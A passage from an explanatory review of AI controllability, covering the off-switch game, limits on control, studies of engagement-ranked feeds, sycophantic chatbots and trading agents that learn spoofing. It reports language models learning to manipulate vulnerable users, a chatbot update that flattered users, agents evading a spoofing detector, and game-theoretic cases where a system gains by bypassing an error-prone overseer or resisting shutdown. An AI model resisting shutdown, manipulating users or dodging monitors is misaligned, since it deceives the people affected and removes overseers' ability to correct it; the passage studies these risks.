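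The time between checks matters a great deal. If revenue and quality each rise by 1 between checks, the designers see total benefit rise from 16 to 17.6, 18.8, 19.7 and then 20. If each rises by 6, total benefit has already risen and fallen back to 16 by the first check, so the designers never see the gain.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this kind of updating guarantees improvement, up to the point where the most sensitive attributes are equal, under three main conditions:

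- The system is efficient, so it lowers an omitted attribute only to raise one in the proxy and wastes none of the resources this frees.
- It changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react.
- It doesn't stop people from changing its objective or switching it off.

Without the efficiency condition, a system might destroy a feed's diversity for a negligible gain in revenue. The only safe policy in that worst case is to switch the system off immediately, which produces no benefit.

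The proof also assumes that the designers can see the state of every attribute and know which ones now matter most. This is a demanding assumption for a feed, because community well-being is hard to measure. Still, meeting it is easier than writing a complete objective. The designers have to judge whether well-being has become scarcer than revenue, and a survey showing that users sleep badly might be enough evidence for that, even without a formula for well-being.

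### Limiting the system's impact

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to forbid the system from changing any attribute that the proxy leaves out, so that any increase in a correctly weighted proxy is a real improvement.

In the example, this rule prevents any loss but also any improvement. With diversity and well-being held at 7, their squares add up to 98 of the 100 allowed, so revenue and quality stay at 1 and total benefit stays at 16.

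Combining the two remedies does better. At each check, the designers put one of the most sensitive attributes and one of the least sensitive in the proxy and freeze the rest. Revenue and diversity first move from 1 and 7 to 5 and 5, which raises total benefit to 18. Quality and well-being then do the same, raising it to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure always ends in the best possible state if the assumptions behind both remedies hold and the benefit and resource functions are suitably smooth and curved, as they are here.

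Limiting a system's impact is hard in practice, because the system has to avoid changing many things that nobody has listed. A limit on impact may also be too strict for a recommender, since any change to a feed affects its readers in some way.

### The off-switch game

Updating a system works only if the system allows it. A robot told to fetch coffee can't fetch it while switched off, so resisting shutdown helps with the task even if the robot has no survival instinct. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple game to find out when a system would do better to leave its off switch alone.

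The system is considering an action and has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the overseer. It can switch itself off, which has a value of 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the overseer to either allow it or switch the system off. The system's objective is to benefit the overseer, but it doesn't know whether the action would do so. The overseer does know, although she can't write her preferences down as a formula.

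Suppose the action is worth +10 to the overseer with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields, on average,

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

A perfect overseer allows the action when it is good and prevents it when it is bad, so deferring to her yields

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The system gains 4 by deferring because the overseer's decision tells it whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a system never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational overseer, and that it gains whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

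Real overseers make mistakes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow for an overseer who makes the wrong choice with some given probability. If she errs with probability e, she wrongly blocks some good actions and wrongly allows some bad ones. Deferring then yields

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Deferring is worth more than acting at once, which is worth 2, only when e is below 0.4. If the overseer decided by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth 1, so the system would do better to ignore her.

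The threshold of 0.4 equals the system's chance of being wrong. Whenever the gain and the loss are the same size and the action is more likely to be good than bad, the system should defer only if the overseer is less likely to be wrong than the system is. The table shows what happens as the system becomes more confident.

| Chance the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a perfect overseer | Defer to one who errs 5% of the time | Defer while e is below |
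|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 | never |

A system that is certain of its objective, and so of an action's value, gains nothing by deferring to an overseer and loses if the overseer makes a mistake. Refusing to defer is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But unjustified certainty is dangerous. Suppose an action produces 10 if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and has a 60% chance of being good. A system that believes the chance is 100% acts at once and produces 2 on average, when it could have produced 6 by deferring to an overseer who blocks bad actions.

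Too much uncertainty about the objective is also a problem, because a system that asks about everything is of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore recommend an appropriate level of uncertainty rather than the highest possible.

### What the game implies for feeds and trading agents

Standard reward formulas don't represent this uncertainty about what people want. A ranker rewarded for each click treats clicks as the goal rather than as evidence of what the user wants, so the argument for deferring doesn't apply to it. The same is true of a trading agent rewarded only for profit.

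Even so, a ranker that only scores posts can't disable its off switch, because none of its possible outputs would do that. Engineers can withdraw it whatever its objective. The risk of resistance shown in the game is more relevant to agents that can run code or change their own settings. For today's feeds and trading agents, the game is more useful for working out when a person's review is worth having.

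The value of deferring to a reviewer depends partly on which mistakes she makes. Wängberg and colleagues let the error rate differ between good and bad actions. A reviewer who approves everything lets through every good and bad action, so deferring to her yields 6 − 4 = 2, the same as having no reviewer. Deferring to one who blocks everything yields 0, the same as switching the system off.

Review also takes time. Wängberg and colleagues give the example of stock trading in milliseconds, where people can't process the data fast enough to make a good decision. If an opportunity disappears before anyone can answer, waiting for an answer has no benefit. A firm can still have people approve slower decisions, such as which strategies an agent may use and how much it may hold, and leave individual orders to the software.

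### Whether full control is possible

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) argues that people can't fully control advanced AI. The paper illustrates four kinds of control with a self-driving car. Under explicit control, the car takes a passenger's request to stop literally and stops in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over where stopping is safe. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without being asked, because it predicts that a workout would do her good.

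Literal obedience is dangerous, and a car that decides everything for its passenger is no longer under her control. Yampolskiy concludes that safety and control trade off against each other, and that no kind of control guarantees both. He also argues against explicit control on logical grounds, since a machine given the order "Disobey!" breaks it whether it obeys or not.

How he states the problem limits how far this applies to feeds and trading agents. He analyses the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and he denies only that people can have both safety and control with complete certainty. He says that people can fully control a simple program that plays tic-tac-toe. He also accepts that people could trade some of a system's capability for some control, and that such a system could be very beneficial at limited risk.

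In a later survey, *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) are more cautious about the proof. They list the uncontrollability of AI as shown only "under degenerate conditions", and they list the claim that people can't reliably interrupt an AI as still open. The order to disobey shows that no machine can follow every possible instruction, but telling a trading agent to "cancel all open orders" involves no contradiction.

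Yampolskiy also cites a theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby that, roughly, the best possible controller must contain a model of what it controls. People can't model a system far more intelligent than they are, so the theorem seems to be a serious obstacle to controlling one. But Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the theorem is about optimal control, and a controller can be good enough without being optimal. For example, an engineer who can't predict which video a ranker will choose next can still turn off autoplay at ten o'clock.

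### Overseers who are mistaken or influenced

The off-switch game allows for human mistakes but assumes that the system can't cause them, and a recommender might. Suppose the user oversees the recommender, and months of recommendations have led her to approve every bad item as well as every good one. The value of deferring to her falls from 6 to 2, and her approval no longer gives any information about whether an item is good. Bob, the convert to conspiracy theories in Carroll, Foote, Russell and colleagues' example, isn't making a mistake by his new standards, so we can't use the game to decide whether his earlier or later judgement should count.

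One reply is to let people decide before the influence begins. For example, a user can set a limit in the morning that she can't easily lift at midnight. Such a limit makes use of the persistence that Li and colleagues require. It also favours her earlier wishes over her later ones, and not everybody will agree that it should. Another reply is to rely on overseers whom the feed hasn't influenced, such as auditors who compare its users with similar people on a chronological feed.

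A trading agent is less likely than a recommender to change its supervisor's values, but it can mislead her through the figures she relies on. If the agent has been spoofing, a risk manager who looks only at daily profit will see an excellent day. The remedy is to monitor more of what the agent does, since the log of cancelled orders would show the spoofing.

### Who holds the controls

Controllability benefits whoever has control of the system. The owner who profited from a ranking change that harmed his users could reverse it at any time but may prefer not to, and finer controls might let him increase the harm. Yampolskiy goes further, arguing that an AI is unsafe if malicious people can control it, and that protecting it against them also takes some control away from everyone else.

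Li and colleagues say that stronger control creates problems, including who may interrupt or override a system, and they don't settle that question. One answer is to divide the controls, so that a user can stop her own feed, the platform can change the weights, and a regulator can order a restriction on both. They will sometimes disagree, for example when a user wants to turn off a limit that a regulator imposed to protect her, so somebody has to decide in advance whose instruction takes priority.

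The objection shows that controllability isn't enough to protect the public, but outside control still depends on it. A court can order a platform to stop showing teenagers a certain kind of video, but the order is useless if the platform's engineers can't make the ranker exclude those videos from teenagers' feeds.

### The cost of control

Controls also make a system less useful. Li and colleagues mention that they can block harmless actions, interrupt people unnecessarily, require extra engineering work and add new ways for the system to fail. They think it may be reasonable to put flexibility first when the stakes are low, but argue that when the stakes are high, losing control may do more harm than an occasional interruption.

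Suppose an automatic stop halts a trading agent by mistake ten times a year, and each mistake costs the firm $20,000 in missed trades. The stop then costs $200,000 a year. It is worth having if it would prevent a runaway episode that does $10 million of damage and the chance of such an episode is above 2% a year.

If half the damage would fall on other traders, the firm stands to lose only $5 million, so the stop pays for itself for the firm only when the chance is above 4%. At 3%, the firm would leave out the stop even though the market as a whole would be better off with it, which is a reason for regulators to require one.

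## Whether engagement ranking changes users or serves their wishes

Controls on a feed are justified only if the feed does something to people that is worth preventing. The user-tampering simulation and the model of moreish content describe what engagement ranking could do, but neither used data from real people. Studies of real feeds bear on three claims: that engagement ranking shows people things they would not choose on reflection, that it changes their attitudes or habits, and that it harms them. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a feed of celebrity gossip might waste someone's evening without changing their opinions.

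Most of the studies give effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ from one another. If answers follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.1 SD moves a person from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile, and a rise of 0.03 SD to about the 51st.

### Posts that users say they don't want

The most direct evidence on the first claim comes from a study of Twitter before it became X. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking chose for each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The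 table gives the effect of engagement ranking compared with showing the most recent tweets.

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the opposing side | −0.17 |
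| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the engagement-ranked tweets overall, which gives some support to the view that these systems serve demand. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological selection. Twitter's internal tests had found that engagement ranking made people spend longer on the service, so for politics, users' behaviour conflicts with their stated preference.

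Users' stated preferences were not especially high-minded either. Milli and colleagues built a third timeline from the ten tweets each person had rated highest. It contained less anger and less partisan content, but almost all of the drop in partisan content came from removing tweets by the other side, and hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed roughly the same. The pool held only about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked by engagement ranking, so a larger pool might have included civil tweets from opponents that people would have welcomed.

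A quick survey answer is also a weak substitute for reflection, since people may give the answer that sounds respectable. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The algorithm influenced even the chronological selection, because people often follow accounts it has shown them. X has changed its ranking formula since 2023, so the size of the gap may be different today.

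### Switching the algorithm on and off

The best-known experiment on whether engagement ranking changes users found no detectable effect on their political attitudes. During the 2020 US election campaign, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months and left the others on the default ranking. The chronological group spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts.

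*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a likely reason. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one or the other for about seven weeks and paid them to stick to it. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so the experiment tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

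| | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues that Republicans stress | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Disliked Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

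Switching the algorithm on changed people's answers in every row, but switching it off produced no changes larger than chance would explain. People who switched it on moved 0.12 SD in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events, and their engagement rose by 0.14 SD.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists. Following an account brings its posts into the chronological feed too, so switching the algorithm off later does not restore the feed a person had before. The Meta experiment switched people from a ranking they were already using, so it could measure only the effect of turning the ranking off.

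The three groups that had used the algorithm gave similar answers, which fits this account. But users had chosen their original feeds, and those on the chronological feed were older and better educated. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and found the same pattern, though they can't rule out a difference in personality, such as a stronger wish for control.

The experiment also doesn't show that the engagement objective caused the shift. X's algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 31.3% to 34.2% and cut posts by news organisations from 26.7% of the feed to 11.3%. Engagement ranking might do this by itself if activists draw more replies than newspapers do, but an owner can also tilt a feed on purpose. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* tried to separate these two explanations on TikTok by comparing the videos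 shown to automated accounts with those they would have received if ranking had depended only on likes, views and similar figures. It concluded that engagement did not explain a Republican skew.

Neither the Meta experiment nor the one on X changed affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

### Moving particular posts up or down

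Two other experiments did change it by altering which posts people saw in the algorithmic feed. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) worked without X's cooperation. They built a browser extension that intercepted the feed, had a language model score each political post, and reordered the posts before the user saw them. The model checked each post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and marked it as hostile if it expressed at least four.

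The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 users, and the reordering began on the fourth day. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, a preprint by Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), reports that one treatment group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group, and by the end its members rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100. The other treatment group saw 23% more, and its ratings fell by 2.5 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of change in American opinion. The margins of error are wide, and the true effect for the first group could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees.

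This experiment shows that seeing hostile posts makes people more hostile, but not that engagement ranking promotes such posts. Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones. Evidence that ranking does promote hostile posts comes from Milli and colleagues' audit, in which Twitter's ranking selected more hostile tweets than the chronological feed did.

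In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer test, from September 2024 to February 2025. They assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to the platforms' own rankings or to one of five alternatives. Some alternatives moved constructive posts up, one of these also moved hostile posts down, and another added news from reliable outlets with a range of political leanings. On average across the five, polarisation fell by 0.027 SD, and the gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Only two of the five had a statistically significant effect on their own. The alternatives did not reduce support for partisan violence, improve knowledge of the news or increase empathy towards the other side.

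Under the alternative rankings, participants spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook but 19 more on X. If X's own ranking had already maximised active time, outsiders should not have been able to raise it by accident, so X either pursues something else or maximises time imperfectly. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD, mainly in the group that received extra news and in one that received posts contradicting political stereotypes.

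### Who leads on YouTube

Critics have accused YouTube of drawing viewers step by step towards extreme videos. Testing this requires knowing what viewers would have watched without the recommendations. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used automated accounts that copied the viewing histories of 125 Americans from a large panel recorded in 2021 and 2022. Most of the 125 had watched at least some far-right material.

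For each person, four accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched, while the other three followed simple rules, such as always taking the top recommendation. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person chose, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. When an account with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, but they lingered on the homepage.

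This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube's recommendations alone were pulling viewers to extremes in those years. YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2019, so the result doesn't rule out that earlier versions did so. The method also takes viewers' tastes as given. If recommendations had helped form someone's liking for far-right videos in 2018, that liking would be counted as the viewer's own preference. Automated accounts can't show whether a recommender changes people, because they have no opinions to change.

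Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube's interface for *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* and recruited 8,883 people across four experiments on gun control and the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, some people received recommendations that mostly matched the slant of the video they had just watched, while others received an even mix. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched and for how long, but had no substantial effect on their opinions. In the fourth experiment, a sequence of increasingly extreme videos also had little effect on opinions.

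Each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on small groups of vulnerable people. A recommender that changed its users as slowly as the one in the 13-day example would have looked harmless in this experiment.

### Well-being with and without the platform

The evidence for the third claim, harm, is the least closely tied to ranking, because the largest experiments removed the whole platform. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) paid 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users to deactivate their accounts before the 2020 US election. A randomly chosen 27% stayed away for six weeks and the rest for one. Afterwards, everyone reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

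The longer break improved emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after Allcott and colleagues corrected for testing many outcomes. They cite a review in which the average psychological intervention improved emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations, more than four times the Facebook effect.

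People who left Facebook spent most of the freed time on other apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it on other apps. The experiment therefore mostly compares Facebook or Instagram with other apps, some of which may also rank by engagement. Its participants were all willing to leave for $25 a week, so they may value the platforms less than other users do.

The experiments that changed only the ranking found no lasting effect on well-being. Gauthier and colleagues found none from switching X's algorithm on or off, and Stray and colleagues found none after several months of alternative rankings. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale while using the feed, but the difference had disappeared by the final survey.

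A platform can also harm people without ranking anything. Allcott and colleagues cite research by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, who found that Facebook worsened students' mental health as it spread through American colleges in 2004 and 2005, before it had a news feed. The harm could have come from students comparing their lives with other people's, which a chronological feed would not prevent.

### Adolescents

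The Los Angeles verdict and the cases settled since concern people who began using these services as children, but all of Allcott and colleagues' participants were adults. Their exploratory analysis suggests that women aged 18 to 24 account for the Instagram effect. That fits the worry about teenage girls, but the researchers had not planned the comparison, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the result.

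Most research on adolescents is correlational. It finds that teenagers who use social media heavily tend to have worse mental health, but unhappy teenagers may also turn to their phones more. Allcott and colleagues tested correlational methods on their own data. The resulting estimates differed from those of the experiment, and not always in the same direction, so correlational estimates can't be corrected simply by lowering them.

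Two official US reviews in 2023 drew different but compatible lessons from this literature. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded, in *Social Media and Adolescent Health*, that the research did not support the claim that social media causes changes in adolescents' health across the population. The Surgeon General said in the advisory *Social Media and Youth Mental Health* that nobody could yet conclude that the platforms were safe enough for children, and urged precautions. These conclusions are compatible because researchers have not proved that the platforms are either harmful or safe.

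Neither review separates the effects of engagement ranking from those of messaging, public like counts or lost sleep. A population average could also hide serious harm to a minority. If 5% of teenagers got worse by 0.5 SD and nobody else changed, the average would move by only 0.025 SD, which is too little for most studies to detect.

### Why null results and positive results can both be right

Sample size explains some of the disagreement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance threshold, a simple experiment needs about 15.7/d² people per group. That is about 1,600 per group for an effect of 0.1 SD and about 17,400 for 0.03 SD. Researchers need fewer people if they also survey them beforehand and adjust for the earlier answers, but a small experiment may still miss a small effect.

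The comparison feed also matters, because moving people to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and their effects may cancel out. If, for example, seeing fewer uncivil posts makes users 2 degrees warmer towards the opposing party and seeing more political posts makes them 2 degrees cooler, an experiment that does both will find no overall effect. Piccardi and colleagues moved only one kind of post, so they had a better chance of detecting its effect.

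Platforms also change their feeds while researchers are studying them. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the 2020 election, during Guess and colleagues' experiment. Guess and colleagues had found that people on the default ranking saw 40.9% less untrustworthy content than people on the chronological feed. Using other data, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy news fell by about 24% as a share of news views while the changes were in force.

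If the emergency changes had lowered the default feed's figure by 24% throughout the experiment and had not affected the chronological feed, the gap between the two feeds would have been about 22% without them. This probably overcorrects, because the changes were in effect for only part of the experiment and the two teams measured untrustworthiness differently. Even so, the effect is large enough to make the default ranking of late 2020 unrepresentative of Facebook's usual ranking.

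Finally, all these experiments assigned treatments to individuals, while their friends and the people who write the posts carried on as before. A politician with a million followers, perhaps fifty of them in a study, has no reason to write differently because those fifty see fewer angry posts. If the platform changed everyone's ranking, her angry posts would lose most of their audience and she might change her tone. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarisation more than their experiment did, partly for this reason and partly because their extension could not alter feeds on phones, but they could not test this. By the same logic, engagement ranking may already have changed what people write, so even a chronological feed may contain posts written to suit the algorithm.

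### Chatbots trained to please

Language models make it easier to test what happens when a system learns from people's reactions, because developers can train one version on approval and compare it with another. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and withdrew it a few days later because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check.

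In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others normally. An audit that looked only at average behaviour could miss the manipulation.

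*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) later extended the result to competition for an audience. El and Zou trained models to write social media posts preferred by simulated readers. Engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%, even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful.

Both experiments used simulated people, who may be easier to fool than real ones. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested flattery on 1,604 real participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). People who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. Yet they rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. Asking Twitter users what they wanted exposed a fault in the engagement ranking of political posts, but asking these participants would have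 favoured the chatbot that served them worse.

### The experiment nobody has run

The first of the three claims is well supported in a narrow form. On one platform in 2023, engagement ranking showed people political posts they said they didn't want, although it did slightly better than a chronological feed on posts overall. On the second claim, randomised experiments on X show that ranking can change people's political opinions, their feelings about opponents and the accounts they follow. The changes are small, and it is uncertain how much of them comes from the engagement objective rather than the platform's other choices. None of these experiments tests the third claim, user tampering, which would require showing that a recommender chose its posts because the change in users increased engagement later.

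The third claim remains unproven for ranking. Giving up Facebook makes adults slightly happier on average, but changing how a feed ranks posts has had no detectable lasting effect on their well-being. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on adolescents.

A better experiment would compare engagement ranking with a ranking that differed only in its objective. It would assign whole communities, such as towns or groups of schools, to one ranking or the other, so that friends and local writers all experienced the same one. It would run for at least a year, on phones as well as computers, and include people new to the platform, since Gauthier and colleagues' results suggest that the first exposure matters most. Participants would wait at least a day before judging what they had seen, and researchers would track their sleep and mental health as well as their opinions. The platform would have to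 record every change it made to the feed during the experiment.

An experiment that assigns whole communities needs far more people than one that assigns individuals, because neighbours tend to resemble one another. If each community has 1,000 participants and 1% of the variation in answers lies between communities, it needs about eleven times as many. Detecting an effect of 0.03 SD would then take roughly 190 communities in each group, or some 380,000 people in all. A browser extension can't reach that many, so the study would need the platform's cooperation or a regulator able to require it.

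## Whether trading agents learn manipulation and collusion from profit alone

Even where false orders are profitable, an agent has to discover them by trial and error, and it might settle on an honest strategy first. Nearly all the evidence on whether agents learn to manipulate comes from simulated markets, since researchers can't release an agent on a real exchange to see whether it breaks the law.

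### When a false order is the shortest route

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) presents a very simple model of when spoofing is profitable. A trader in a rising market wants to increase her holdings of two futures contracts, α and β. Her possible holdings form a grid of six squares, where a step up or down buys or sells α and a step right or left buys or sells β. She can't enter one square because too few people are trading β for her order to go through. Each step subtracts 1 from her total reward, and reaching the target square adds to it.

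An honest trader who starts on the square beside the obstacle needs four steps to get around it, selling α, buying β twice and then buying α back. A spoofer first places a large false order that draws other traders into the market for β. In the model, this moves the obstacle, and the spoofer reaches the target in two steps.

The model discounts each later step by 5%. If the trader keeps earning 1 at every step after she reaches the target, the honest route is worth about 12.6 and the spoofed route 16.1. The cost of the false order would have to rise from 1 to about 4.5 before the honest route was worth more. This fits the experiments by Martínez-Miranda and colleagues, in which fines that raised the cost to 4.53 removed spoofing from the best strategy. Making the false order unreliable worked less well, since spoofing was still among the best actions in some squares even when the order had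 only a 10% chance of moving the obstacle.

The researchers calculated the best strategy for the trader in this model from a complete description of the market, so she does not learn it from experience. They also chose a grid on which manipulation could be optimal, and say it might not be optimal on other grids.

### An agent that discovers spoofing

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) put a learning agent into a much more detailed market. It contained 500 traders who bid at random around a private valuation, 500 who compared the price with their own estimate of value, and ten high-frequency traders who predicted price movements from the order book. A hand-written spoofing program made money in this market at the expense of the high-frequency traders.

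Byrd then replaced the program with an agent that used Q-learning, the method Kasirzadeh and Evans used in their simulation of user tampering. The agent's reward was the profit on each completed trade, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange. It could buy at once, bid slightly below the market price, refresh or cancel its bids, sell everything, or do nothing. Nothing in the reward or the training encouraged it to spoof.

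After ten simulated days of training, the agent earned about as much as the hand-written spoofer, and for most bid sizes it earned more. Byrd also ran the agent's orders through a detector that scores behaviour from 0 (honest) to 1 (spoofing). The table shows average daily results, with the spoofing agent's profit taken from the largest bids tested. The last column excludes the high-frequency trader with the fastest connection.

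| Agent | Detector score | Agent's profit | Result for each other high-frequency trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest rules | 0.000 | $517 | −$1,654 |
| Learner unable to post or cancel bids | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Learner with every action | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Same, detector applied to reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Same, detector applied to choice of action | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

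In the earlier spoofing example, the seller gained what the buyers lost. Here the unconstrained agent gained less than 1% of what the ten high-frequency traders lost. Almost all the rest went to the thousand slower traders, and Byrd suggests this was because the high-frequency traders could no longer exploit them. A spoofer's profit can therefore be a poor measure of how much it disrupts a market.

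The simulation made spoofing easy for the agent to discover. The agent had only six actions, its connection was hundreds of times faster than anyone else's, and the high-frequency traders always reacted to the order book the same way. Real traders might learn to ignore false orders or trade against them. The unconstrained agent did suffer rare but very large losses, which Byrd thinks happened when other traders accepted its false bids.

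### Steering the agent away with a detector

The last two rows of the table show Byrd's remedy, which uses a spoofing detector. The detector is a neural network trained on twenty-action sequences, some of them from the hand-written spoofer. Its only inputs are whether each action placed or cancelled an order and whether the order was to buy or sell. On about 522,000 sequences not used in training, it missed one case of spoofing and raised 36 false alarms.

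Byrd tried two ways of using the detector. The first multiplies the reward for a profitable sale by one minus the detector's score, so a $1,000 profit with a score of 0.9 counts as $100. The second leaves the reward unchanged. Before each move, it adds each possible action in turn to the agent's recent history, scores the result, and makes the agent less likely to choose actions that would look like spoofing.

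Both methods cut the detector score by at least 90% and left the agent with about a third of the unconstrained agent's profit. They also eliminated its very large losses. Byrd concludes that an agent can remain profitable without learning to spoof.

The table also shows that, under either method, the other high-frequency traders still lost nearly fifty times as much as they did with the learner that couldn't post or cancel bids. The agent may have found another way to profit from traders who read the order book, one that the detector doesn't score as spoofing. Byrd defines spoofing as a high score from the detector and acknowledges that the method can inhibit only what the detector recognises. In earlier work that Byrd cites, Wang and Wellman trained a spoofing agent to escape a detector by disguising its orders as market making, the legitimate business of offering both to buy and to sell.

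### Traders who learn not to compete

Tacit collusion needs no false orders, so a spoofing detector wouldn't catch it. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether agents could learn it in an extended version of a standard market model by the economist Albert Kyle. In each period, four kinds of participant trade a new short-lived asset:

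- *Informed speculators* know what the asset will pay at the end of the period.
- *Noise traders* buy or sell random amounts for reasons unrelated to its value.
- *Information-insensitive investors*, such as pension funds that want a hedge, buy when the price is below its usual level and sell when it is above, whatever the news.
- *A market maker* sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, but not who placed them. It sets the price to limit both its own holdings and its pricing errors.

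A speculator's profit is the gap between value and price, multiplied by the amount bought. Suppose two speculators know an asset is worth $12 more than usual, and each unit they buy raises the price by $1.

| | Units bought by each | Price rise | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4 and 4 | $8 | $16 and $16 |
| Both hold back, as in a cartel | 3 and 3 | $6 | $18 and $18 |
| One breaks ranks | 4.5 and 3 | $7.50 | $20.25 and $13.50 |

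Both speculators earn more if they both hold back, but either can gain another $2.25 by buying more while the other holds back. A human cartel would agree not to do this, but the simulated speculators can't communicate or see each other's orders.

Dou and colleagues gave each speculator a Q-learning algorithm. A situation consists of the last period's price and asset value and the current asset value. After each trade, the algorithm updates its estimate for the order size it chose in that situation:

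new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate for next situation)

Here α is the forgetting rate, set at 0.01, and ρ is the weight on future profit, set at 0.95. The agents choose at random at first and gradually shift to the option with the highest estimate. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions, each running until neither agent had changed its strategy for a million periods.

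They measured collusion as

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

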